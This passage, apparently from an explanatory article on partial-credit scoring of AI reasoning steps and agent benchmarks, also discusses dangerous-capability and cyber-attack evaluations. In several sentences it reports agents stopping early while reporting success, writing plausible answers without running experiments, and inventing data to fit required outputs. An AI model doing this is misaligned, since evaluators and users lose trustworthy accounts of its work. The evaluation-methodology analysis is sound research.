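| Detached from them | not used | 0.649 |

The first row applies two marking rules to the same answers, so the choice of rule accounts for the entire 14-percentage-point difference. The consistency rule gave the point to 1,444 answers, of which 408 were wrong. It also gave zero to 121 right answers because they didn't fit the answer to question 2.

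The figures of 0.558 and 0.649 both count only correct answers, so follow-through credit doesn't contribute to the difference between them. The two groups saw question 3 presented in different ways, but other conditions differed too. The first group took the survey on a commercial platform, with all the questions on one page. The second took it on a university server in a later year, with fewer questions, one per page and in shuffled order. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random.

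Seeing the questions together may still have led some students to repeat a wrong answer. When questions 1 and 2 were next to each other, 5.6% of students chose one particular wrong option for both, compared with 2.8% when they were apart. This is a problem for the consistency rule, because a student can earn the point on question 3 by repeating the previous answer without thinking. A calculation is better suited to follow-through credit, because the student has to work out a new answer from the earlier one.

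Ene and Webb nevertheless recommend keeping the three questions together and marking them for consistency, so that instructors can compare results. They also found that between 2014 and 2017 the commercial platform marked question 3 solely for correctness, for all its users. A university that marked its own copies by the official rule would have scored higher on this question than universities using the platform for that reason alone.

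### Step labels for AI reasoning

Researchers face a similar choice when they label the steps in an AI model's written reasoning to train or test models that judge reasoning step by step. One early dataset, PRM800K, has labels for about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. ProcessBench, from 2025, labels only the earliest wrong step. This avoids deciding how much credit later steps deserve, but it ignores any skill they show. The student with the falling ball would get the same label as one who made the same slip and then used the wrong formula for energy.

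Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioProcessBench*, labelled all 23,497 steps in 3,872 pieces of reasoning about audio recordings. They call a step "locally valid" if it follows from what comes just before it and adds no new mistake. This is much narrower than follow-through credit, because a locally valid step after an error counts as correct only if it restates or organises what the model has already said. If it uses the error to reach a conclusion, it counts as wrong.

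Suppose a model claims to hear a dog bark when there is no dog, then uses the bark to choose an answer. An examiner giving follow-through credit would reward the second step if the inference is sound. Zhao and colleagues label that step wrong and give it the same error type as the original mistake, a false claim that a sound exists.

This makes their error counts harder to interpret. False claims about what is present or absent account for 32% of wrong steps, and faulty reasoning for 9%. But if a model reports a bark that isn't in the recording, several steps can be counted as false claims about what is present or absent, even if the later ones follow correctly from that single mistake.

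Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) withhold credit more broadly in *AgentProcessBench*, a benchmark of 8,509 labelled steps from AI agents that use tools such as web search. After an error, every step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. They call this "error propagation". Despite its similar name, error propagation has the opposite effect to the exam boards' "error carried forward". It works much like gated scoring, except that an agent can start earning credit again by fixing its mistake.

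### Choosing the best of several attempts

Fan and colleagues tested whether their rule helps an evaluator model choose among eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents. The evaluator first classifies each attempt as successful or not, then uses its step labels to choose one of the successful ones. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the chosen attempt was right. In the first column of results, the evaluator did not use step labels and took the first attempt it had classified as successful.

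| Evaluator | No step labels | Errors propagated | Each step judged independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6 | 58.5 | 52.8 |

For the last two evaluators, judging each step independently gave worse results than ignoring the steps. This would happen if good work after a mistake made a bad attempt look good. Suppose one attempt goes wrong at the second of ten steps and then builds sensibly on the mistake. Judged independently, nine of its steps are good. A successful ten-step attempt with two harmless but useless steps has only eight good ones, so an evaluator that counts good steps would choose the failed attempt. If the evaluator propagates the error by also marking the later steps as bad, the failed attempt has only one good step.

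However, the evidence is limited. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 53 questions. If the set was that size, switching from propagated to independent labels gained two questions for the first evaluator and lost seven and three for the other two. Only the loss of seven looks hard to explain by chance, and even that depends on how many questions changed in each direction.

Fan and colleagues suggest that propagation helps when the evaluator is good at spotting how errors spread, but their other results give little support for this. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the human labels on 61.8% of GAIA steps and its thinking version on 60.2%, yet propagation seemed to hurt the first and help the second.

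Propagated labels also make it harder to compare agents. If two agents make a mistake at step 3, and one stops there while the other continues to step 10, the first has two correct steps out of three and the second has two out of ten. Fan and colleagues saw something like this with Qwen3-4B. It had the lowest success rate of their five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks.

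### Skill at a step and usable results

Exam boards and Fan and colleagues can both be right, because they use marks for different purposes. A teacher wants to know whether the student can calculate kinetic energy, and 8 marks out of 9 fairly reflects what the student with the falling ball can do. But someone designing equipment to withstand the impact needs the right power, and 250 watts is only a quarter of that. A benchmark that reports follow-through credit as a success rate would badly mislead that designer.

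Follow-through credit is an imperfect measure of skill because each system starts a step from its own earlier answers, which may make the step easier or harder. A run that supplies the correct earlier answers instead gives every system the same starting values. If a failed step stops a system altogether, it produces no later steps to mark.

This kind of marking also works only for some kinds of links between steps. If a calculation starts from a wrong number, a marker can redo it with that number and check the result. But if a code reviewer reports a bug in a correct program, there is nothing to recalculate, and the reviewer's explanation may be consistent with the report and still deserve no credit.

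### What an automatic grader would need

An automatic grader needs the earlier answer to work out what should follow from it. *Affordances offered by e-assessment tools* cites Greenhow's point that a computer can judge several skills in one question only if the question's author breaks it into steps, whereas a human marker can look at the working. A benchmark for AI systems could have a separate field for each intermediate result.

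The grader also needs a program that calculates the later answer from any earlier one. For code, the grader could run a reference version of the second function on the output of the system's first function and compare the result with the system's later answer. The designer would have to set a tolerance for rounding, list impossible values, and decide how to score trivial cases and right answers that don't follow from the earlier mistake.

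Having a language model do all this by reading the response is riskier. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of attempts. A grader that misses the first error may not recalculate anything. Zhao and colleagues also found that several of the stronger models were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, so a model should preferably not grade its own responses.

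It is safer to have the model only extract the intermediate answers and let a program do the recalculation. The tester can then check the grader by planting known mistakes in correct solutions, updating the later steps to match, and seeing whether those steps keep their marks. A second set of solutions, in which some later steps contain new mistakes, would show whether the grader is too generous.

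The grader should record separately whether each answer is right and whether it follows from the one before. The student with the falling ball got all three answers wrong, but the second and third follow correctly. With both records, a teacher can see what the student knows, and an engineer can see that none of the numbers is safe to use.

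## Partial credit for unfinished sequences

A marker can give follow-through credit only if the candidate carries on after a mistake. AI agents often get stuck, run out of time, or stop early and report success. The tester then has to decide how much credit to give for the part of the task they finished. Strict success scoring gives none, while other measures give partial credit in amounts that can vary widely.

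### Four measures of the same run

Suppose a task has n checkpoints, which are results or actions the tester can check for. As before, r is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. Let w be the number of points the designer assigns to a checkpoint.

- Strict success: r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.
- Steps before the first failure: r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…rₙ. Divided by n, this is gated scoring on a straight chain.
- Share of checkpoints, which is flat scoring: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.
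- Weighted points: (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

An agent that passes checkpoints 1, 2 and 4 out of five gets 0 for strict success, 2 out of 5 (40%) for steps before the first failure, and 60% for its share of checkpoints. With weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, it gets 50% of the points. (The "partial credit model" is something else, a statistical model of ability.)

Robotics researchers often count the steps completed before the first failure. In *CALVIN* (2021), a simulated benchmark, a robot arm follows written instructions to perform tasks such as pushing a block or closing a drawer. The standard test has 1,000 sequences of five instructions, and the main score is the average number of tasks completed in a row. *GR-2* (2024) reported an average of 4.64, *Chain of World* (2026) reported 4.47, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 3.63.

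The average doesn't determine how many sequences the robot finished. If the average is L, the share of finished sequences is at least L − 4 and at most L/5. An average of 4.64 means the robot finished between 64% and 93% of sequences, while with an average of 3.63 it could have finished anywhere from none to 73%. Researchers usually also publish the shares of sequences with at least one, two, three, four and five tasks completed in a row. These five shares add up to the average, and the last is strict success.

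The share of checkpoints is the simplest partial score. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a simulated workplace, uses it without any adjustment. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, added a bonus for finishing. Their agents do 175 tasks in an imaginary software company, and each checkpoint carries points for its importance. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

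On a ten-point task, an agent with nine points scores 45% and an agent with ten scores 100%, so the last point is worth eleven times as much as any other. The completion bonus also makes the average score hard to interpret, but readers can remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the results from 2025, completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Without the bonus, its average share of points was 2 × 39.3 − 30.3, or 48.3%. It earned full points on the tasks it completed, so it must have earned about 26% of the points on the others.

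Weighted points suit work with many parts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubric for each paper is a tree whose leaves are the smallest requirements. A judge model passes or fails each leaf, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A leaf's weight in the final score is therefore the product of the weights on the path from the root. If a rubric has two equally weighted branches, one with two equally weighted leaves and the other with fifty, each leaf counts for 25% of the final score on the first branch and 1% on the second.

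### What partial credit adds

A strict success criterion can't separate systems that all fail. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on reproducing the computed results of 30 physics papers. A run counted as a success if it scored above 90% on each of four dimensions, and no agent succeeded on any paper. The weighted scores ranged from 17.9% to 34%, which at least shows the best agent was well ahead.

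Partial scores also show progress before any model completes the full sequence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If only full completions had counted, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as models that completed only the first few steps.

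Later tests also used partial credit to compare models that rarely finish. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the institute's US counterpart, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. One success in ten is hard to tell apart from none, but Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reached step 11.

A partial score can also track a single attempt over time. In PaperBench, OpenAI's o1 was ahead of human researchers in the early hours, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. A pass-or-fail result at the end would not have shown this pattern.

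Counting steps before the first failure gives no information about the steps after it. For example, Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

### How checkpoints and weights change the score

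How finely a designer divides a task can change the score a good deal. Suppose a task has four checkpoints and an agent passes only the first, collecting some data, for a score of 25%. If the designer splits data collection into five checkpoints, the same work scores 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Opening steps such as finding a file or logging in are easy to split and check, so they can account for most of the score when all checkpoints are worth equal points.

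*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research tasks, reports several measures that treat partial credit differently. Each checkpoint contains smaller steps. One measure is the share of checkpoints with every step correct, another averages the fraction correct within each checkpoint, and a third pools all the steps. In a task with a one-step checkpoint and a nine-step checkpoint, an agent that completes the single step and eight of the nine scores 50%, 94% and 90% on these measures. An agent that completes only the single step scores 50%, 50% and 10%. The first measure scores the two agents equally, while the third, which gives the larger checkpoint nine times the weight of the smaller one, puts them 80 points apart.

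Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching a paper's results would be enough to define a replication, but PaperBench also gives credit for writing the code and for running it, so that performance "improves incrementally". This makes the benchmark more informative about weak agents, but it also raises their scores. In a cheaper version that grades only whether the code appears correct, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code score is a poor substitute for the full one.

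No set of weights is neutral. Even equal weights are a choice, since they give an hour of debugging the same credit as opening a folder. PaperBench weights requirements by importance to the paper rather than difficulty. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) instead gives easy, medium and hard subtasks weights of 1, 2 and 3, and also reports the unweighted rate. Importance is the better basis if the score should reflect the value of the work, while difficulty makes more sense for comparing ability.

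Changing the step weights can reverse the ranking of two systems even when their answers stay the same. In a hypothetical example, system P completes every step in half of its four-step chains and no steps in the others, while system Q completes only the first two steps of every chain. Both score 50% with equal weights. With weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, P still scores 50% but Q falls to 25%. With weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, P remains at 50% and Q rises to 75%.

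The same thing happens in PRBench's published results. Qiu and colleagues give 5% of the weight to understanding the method, 30% to the code, 60% to the accuracy of the data and 5% to completeness. The last two columns below show recalculated scores, first with equal weights and then with only code and data, still weighted 1 to 2.

| Agent | Method | Code | Data | Complete | Official score | Equal weights | Code and data only |
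|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 28.3 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 | 43.9 | 12.4 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5 | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67.0 | 17.9 | 36.7 | 13.3 |

DeepSeek V3.2 is ahead of GLM-5 on the official score but behind it when only code and data count. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, so this isn't evidence that either model is better. Method and completeness, the easy parts, make up only a tenth of the weight but 40% of DeepSeek's official score (7.4 of 18.5 points).

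GPT-5.3-Codex has the highest score in all four dimensions, so no set of weights could put either of the other two models ahead of it. Reweighting can reverse the order of two systems only if each is ahead on at least one checkpoint. If testers publish the pass rate for every checkpoint, readers can see which comparisons depend on the weights.

### High scores with almost nothing finished

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 461 experiments from AI research papers. Each agent received a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. Scores on separate aspects, such as the design or the code, reached 20–35%, but the best agent produced a complete and working experiment only 0.5% of the time.

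Part of this gap arises because the design and code scores are the average share of criteria met, while an experiment counts as complete only if it meets every criterion. An agent that met 20% of the criteria in each experiment would score 20% without completing a single experiment, so a design score of 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of the designs were right.

The strict score also has problems when success rates are this low. Kon and colleagues used it to rank o3-mini (0.5%) ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.4%). They ran the code for only some of the experiments, 420 for o3-mini and 235 for Claude, so these percentages correspond to about two successes for o3-mini and one for Claude. Claude's code was both appropriate and runnable in 14.9% of cases, compared with 2.9% for o3-mini, a much larger difference in Claude's favor.

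Partial scores can reward work that only looks finished. Kon and colleagues found that some agents often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, and earned high marks for design and code. Qiu and colleagues saw agents invent data to satisfy the required output format. Invented data should fail on accuracy but could earn points for completeness, which depends on whether the required files exist and contain something non-trivial.

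The gap between partial and finished work remains large for much newer models. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks, each of which involves reproducing a result from a scientific paper, in fields from chemistry to robotics. Ten agent setups, including ones with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had average weighted scores between 27.5% and 59.1%. The best setup fully reproduced only 13 results. For 71 of the 93 tasks, no setup fully reproduced the result.

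Even "fully reproduced" allows some failures here, because it means a weighted score above 90%. The median task has 38 criteria. If they had equal weights, an agent could fail three and still pass, even if one of the three was the task's central claim. A designer can prevent this with a group rule that makes the central result essential. *AgentTime* (2026), which compares agents across several benchmarks, notes that OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every checkpoint, while PaperBench has no pass mark.

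### Right answers after a wrong step

Counting steps before the first failure assumes that a failure spoils the steps after it. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues tested this assumption on arithmetic in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026). They gave 15 openly available language models two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 simple operations, each using earlier results. They then checked every intermediate value the models wrote down. A step counted as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values, much as in follow-through marking.

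For the ten models that usually showed their steps, the correct opening stretch fell from 88.8% of the steps in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step ones, but its length rose from about 4.4 steps to about 27. The percentage is higher for short procedures because they end before most models make a mistake. A model with a constant 3.9% chance of an error at each step would have an average opening stretch of 89% of a 5-step procedure and 25% of a 95-step one, close to the real figures.

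The fall in the percentage is therefore poor evidence that individual steps get harder in long procedures. The kinds of mistake are better evidence. Losing track of the procedure, for example by skipping a step or using the wrong earlier value, accounted for 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. Whether or not steps get harder, a tester shouldn't compare opening stretches as percentages across chains of different lengths.

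A more direct problem for first-failure scoring is that models often reached the right answer despite a wrong intermediate step. For seven of the ten models, this happened in 12–20% of all examples. For Magistral Small, a model from Mistral, about two in five right answers came after a wrong step.

Sometimes a wrong step doesn't affect the final result. One of the procedures starts with 8 and 7 and calculates 15, 8, 1, 1 and finally 8. The last step uses the third value but not the fourth. A model that wrote 2 as the fourth value would still finish with the correct 8, but its opening stretch of correct steps would be only three out of five. Gated scoring with an accurate dependency graph would remove credit only for the fourth step.

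Other steps marked wrong are only imprecise. Panda and colleagues allowed an error of 0.1% at each step. When they allowed 1%, the average share of the procedure that Magistral Small completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%. As with any gated score, a run with a rejected step also loses credit for the steps after it. For most of the models, the first error fell in the first 10–40% of the procedure, so a run that reached the right answer could easily lose more than half its credit.

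The measure therefore suits CALVIN better than it suits written reasoning. In CALVIN, the robot has to complete the tasks in order, and a simulator checks each one. For calculations and research, it makes sense to report the final answer alongside the initial run of correct steps, so that a harmless mistake doesn't look like a failed task.

### When steady progress looks sudden

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Researchers have made this argument about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as language models grow. For example, suppose a chain has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and a failure at any step ends the run.

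| Success at each step | Average steps before the first failure | Finished chains |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52.4% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72.5% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% is a big improvement, but the share of chains finished stays close to zero. The seemingly much smaller rise from 95% to 98% adds 33 percentage points to that share. Someone who tracked only finished chains would miss the early progress and be surprised by the later jump.

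In AISI's results, the average number of steps completed had been rising well before any model finished the attack, so it gave some warning. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished 3 times in 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times in 10. By the summer of 2026, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps.

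One objection is that a leap in strict scores may reflect the change in consequences quite accurately, even if it exaggerates the change in a model's skill. A company is much worse off when an attacker takes over its entire network than when one gets stuck halfway, even if the two attackers differ only slightly in skill.

The underlying skill could also improve suddenly. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts, including 96 in the three it finished. The other seven therefore averaged just under 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6, so most of the rise in the average came from the three finished attempts. Many attempts may stop at a hard stretch near the middle, with the rest fairly easy for a model that gets past it. In that case, a smooth average would hide the barrier.

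With so few attempts, chance could also explain the result. If the two models were equally likely to finish, and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get all three successes about one time in ten. A tester could separate these explanations by running more attempts and publishing the pass rate at each step for a series of models. Steady progress would raise the rates a little at many steps, whereas overcoming a barrier would raise the rate sharply at one step and hardly change the others.

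## Estimating success on a whole task from success on its steps

Success on a whole long task can be so rare that testers never see it. They then often measure the success rate of each step separately and multiply the rates to estimate success on the whole task. The multiplication is exact if each rate comes from runs that passed every earlier step, but tests of separate steps usually start from prepared states.

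### The chain rule

The probability of completing a chain is

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given steps 1 to n − 1)

The success rate on the whole task is the product of the success rates on its steps, with each step's rate measured only among runs that passed all the earlier steps. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the steps depend on one another. For the code reviewer in the invented example of 100 faulty programs, the product is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.27, which matches its end-to-end success rate.

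Multiplying the success rates of the steps adds nothing here, because 27 of the 100 runs finished and can simply be counted. An estimate is useful when very few runs reach the later steps. For example, if each of ten steps has a 50% chance of success, only about one run in 1,000 finishes. A tester can still measure step 8 as often as necessary by supplying the answers to the earlier steps.

The drawback is that these runs reach step 8 without passing the earlier steps, so they may do better or worse there than runs that got there unaided. Multiplying the code reviewer's supplied-answer rates (0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70) gives 21% instead of 27%, because those rates include the harder bugs that the reviewer would have missed unaided.

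### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The error can be much larger over more steps. In a set of ten-step tasks, half might be easy, with a 0.9 chance of success at every step, and half hard, with a 0.3 chance. If a tester starts runs from prepared states at every step of every task, the average success rate at each step will be 0.6.

| Step | Success among runs that got this far | Runs still correct after this step | Product of the average rates |
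|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 89.3% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 17.4% | 0.6% |

If a tester runs 50 easy tasks that each have a 90% chance of passing each step, and 50 hard tasks that each have a 30% chance, about 45 easy and 15 hard tasks pass step one, a success rate of 60%. Three-quarters of the remaining tasks are easy, so the success rate at step two rises to 75%. By step ten, almost all the remaining tasks are easy. Raising 0.6 to the tenth power assumes that half the remaining tasks are hard at every step, so it underestimates the success rate over all ten steps by a factor of 29.

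The tester can avoid this error by multiplying the step success rates within each task and then averaging the results across tasks. An easy task has a 34.9% chance of completion and a hard one has almost none, so the average is 17.4%. This method requires repeated runs to estimate a separate success rate for every step of every task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also separates differences between tasks from the randomness of repeated attempts at one task, because an overall average hides both.

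Multiplying step success rates within each task does not help if the difference arises during the run. For example, an agent might choose a good plan half the time and a bad one otherwise, and that choice might affect every later step. Separate step tests would not detect this effect, because the prepared state replaces the agent's plan with the tester's.

Published projections can contain this kind of averaging without making it clear. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine language models on four kinds of synthetic task and reports an average success rate of 0.61 per step. The paper says it used this rate to project success of 42% on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But 0.61 to the eighth power is 1.9%, and to the hundredth it is practically zero. These projections would make sense if Mittal calculated success separately for each model and type of task and then averaged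 the results, since some pairs would have per-step rates close to 1. If so, the projections average very reliable and very unreliable systems together and don't describe any single system.

### Prepared states that are better than the agent's own

The product of the steps' success rates can also be too high. If an agent passes step one 80% of the time, and passes step two 90% of the time when it starts from the tester's reference solution, the product is 72%. But the agent's own passing solutions to step one may be harder to build on than the reference. If half of them are as good as the reference and the other half lead to success at step two only 50% of the time, the true rate at step two is 70% and end-to-end success is 56%. With five such steps after the first, the product would be 47%, while true end-to-end success would be 13%.

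Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 100 arithmetic chains of 48 steps. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply the previous value by the next number in the first list and add the next number in the second. In a separate test, the model received the correct value after step 24 and had to calculate only the remaining steps.

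When runs started from this prepared midpoint, the failure rate in each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%, so at least 83% of runs would complete the second half. The published results for the full task imply that at most about a third of the runs that were correct at the midpoint finished. Both groups had the right value at step 24, so an inherited error cannot explain the difference. The full task had longer lists to search and kept the model's own reasoning about the first half in its context, and Zhao's design cannot fully separate the effects of these two differences.

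The gap can be smaller. Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents did almost as well on their own correct code as on the developers'. Testers can measure the gap for their own tasks by saving some states that the agent reached unaided, then restarting runs from both those states and the prepared ones.

### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) estimates how likely an agent is to complete tasks that models at the time almost never managed, such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure. The Google DeepMind researchers divided each task into milestones, ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each one, and used the results to calculate an upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task.

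*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one result from Phuong and colleagues. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at all four milestones of a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues first assumed that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at each milestone, then updated this on the ten failures. They reported a 97.5% upper bound below one in 2,700 on the probability of completing the whole task.

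That is a strong conclusion to draw from 40 failures. If the agent had instead failed 40 attempts at the whole task, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 8.6%. The bound from the milestones is more than 200 times lower because the calculation assumes that the agent must pass four separate obstacles and that the uncertainty about each is independent. If the agent could skip a milestone or solve the task another way, the bound could be far too low.

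The method's main advantage is precision. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, show that, if the milestones are necessary and the rates are right, the product varies no more from one experiment to the next than a direct estimate with the same number of runs per milestone. For a task with success rate p and N complete runs, the variance of the direct estimate is p(1 − p)/N. For milestone rates p₁ to pₙ, each measured N times, the variance of the product is approximately

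p² × [(1 − p₁)/(N p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(N p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)/(N pₙ)]

If a task has four milestones, each with a 30% success rate, the true success rate for the whole task is 0.81%. A hundred complete runs would produce no successes 44% of the time, and the direct estimate would have a standard error of 0.90 percentage points. A hundred runs from each milestone would reduce the standard error to 0.25 points. Some of this improvement comes from making more milestone attempts, because most complete runs fail early and attempt only one or two milestones. With the same total number of milestone attempts, the direct estimate would have a standard error of about 0.53 points, still twice that of the milestone-based estimate.

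### Testing the milestone method

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo could sometimes solve, so they could compare the estimates with actual success rates. The tasks had two to eight milestones and included debugging a program, analysing sales data and following a series of puzzles through folders of text files. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. For every milestone after the first, they started from the agent's own successful runs instead of a human-written solution.

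They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in the right order, as well as the right final answer. Under the outcome rule, only the final answer counted. These are the results for seven of the tasks, in per cent, with the average for all ten:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper bound | Strict success | Right final answer |
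|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
| Freon volume | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
| Food sales | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Secret Santa | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Agent script | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of all ten | 44.4 | | 46.1 | 58.2 |

The estimates agreed well with strict success. Only one task, the agent script, had a strict rate outside its interval, and that rate comes from a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, a set of 100 runs would still include at least one success about a quarter of the time.

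When only the final answer counted, the actual success rate was above the upper bound for seven of the ten tasks. Two of these, including the Collatz sequence, exceeded it by less than two percentage points, well within the sampling error of 100 runs. But the scavenger hunt and freon tasks exceeded it by more than 25 points, far too much to be due to chance.

The estimates averaged 13.8 points below the rate of correct final answers, and the difference between the two grading rules accounts for 12.1 of those points. The agents often reached the right answer without submitting every milestone correctly and in order. Underestimating their success is a serious problem for a safety test, because a dangerous task is just as dangerous when completed by an unexpected route. It would matter less for a process whose steps are all compulsory.

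The experiment by Højmark and colleagues does not show how much human-written starting points distort the estimate, because they restarted the agent from its own successes. This measures the rates that the chain rule requires, so the estimate should agree closely with strict success. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions, which could be easier or harder for an agent to continue from than its own work.

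The original evaluation also had a fallback for milestones an agent never passed. At each step, the model generated several continuations, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and a human expert chose the first that seemed to make progress. If the expert chose the one ranked i, the evaluation multiplied the estimated probability of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is at most one half, even when almost any continuation would have worked.

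The resulting estimate can be far too low. One of the ten tasks, which had eight milestones, only required the agent to submit 1 and then keep doubling it. GPT-3.5 completed it 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated its chance of success at 0.4%, which is what choosing the top-ranked continuation eight times would give. Adding more trivial steps would lower the estimate further without making the task harder.

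### What a failed attempt erases

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk from an agent that can keep trying depends mainly on how much progress a failure destroys. Even an accurate estimate of success on one attempt therefore doesn't determine that risk. An intruder may have to start again after a network's defenders detect and remove it, while an agent writing a program usually keeps the files it has finished.

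Let k be the number of milestones, p the chance of passing each one on a single try, and B the total number of tries. Each try at a single milestone counts separately towards B. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. That sequence can start at about B different points, so the chance of completing the task is approximately

B × p^k

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only k successes anywhere among the B tries. There are approximately B^k / k! ways to choose those tries, which gives

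(B × p)^k / k!

where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Both approximations require many tries and a small result, and the second also requires B × p to be small.

With B = 100, p = 0.001 and k = 4, the chance of success is about 1 in 10 billion if failure erases everything and 1 in 240,000 if progress is kept. Keeping progress makes success about 42,000 times more likely, even though the agent is equally good at each milestone in both cases. With a single save point after the second milestone, the chance is about 1 in 200 million.

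Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the 40 failures from the "Implement paper" test. They ask how many tries an agent could make before the data no longer support, with 97.5% confidence, the claim that its risk of completing the task is at most 1%. The answer is 169 tries if failure resets all progress and 10 if progress is kept.

The limits come from the worst case that the data still allow, a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, which gives 40 failures in a row a 2.5% probability. At that rate, four straight successes have a probability of about 0.006%. Such a sequence could start at 166 places in 169 tries, and these probabilities add up to just under 1%. If progress is kept, the agent needs at least four successes among its tries, which has a 0.8% chance with 10 tries and over 1% with 11. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the first limit from 169 to 185,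 but the second limit, 10, is already exact.

An agent could easily make ten tries in one session, and longer campaigns need far more evidence. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000 over a million tries at a four-milestone task, a tester would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if each failure erases the agent's progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps it. A safety report that bounds the risk of one attempt should therefore also state what an agent keeps after a failure and how many tries it is likely to make.

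All these limits assume that, whatever has happened earlier in real use, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. The test does not check this assumption, which would be false if the prepared state were awkward for the agent, if the agent learned from its failures, or if its attempts had a common cause of success. The model also excludes alternative routes, which were the main source of error in the test by Højmark and colleagues.

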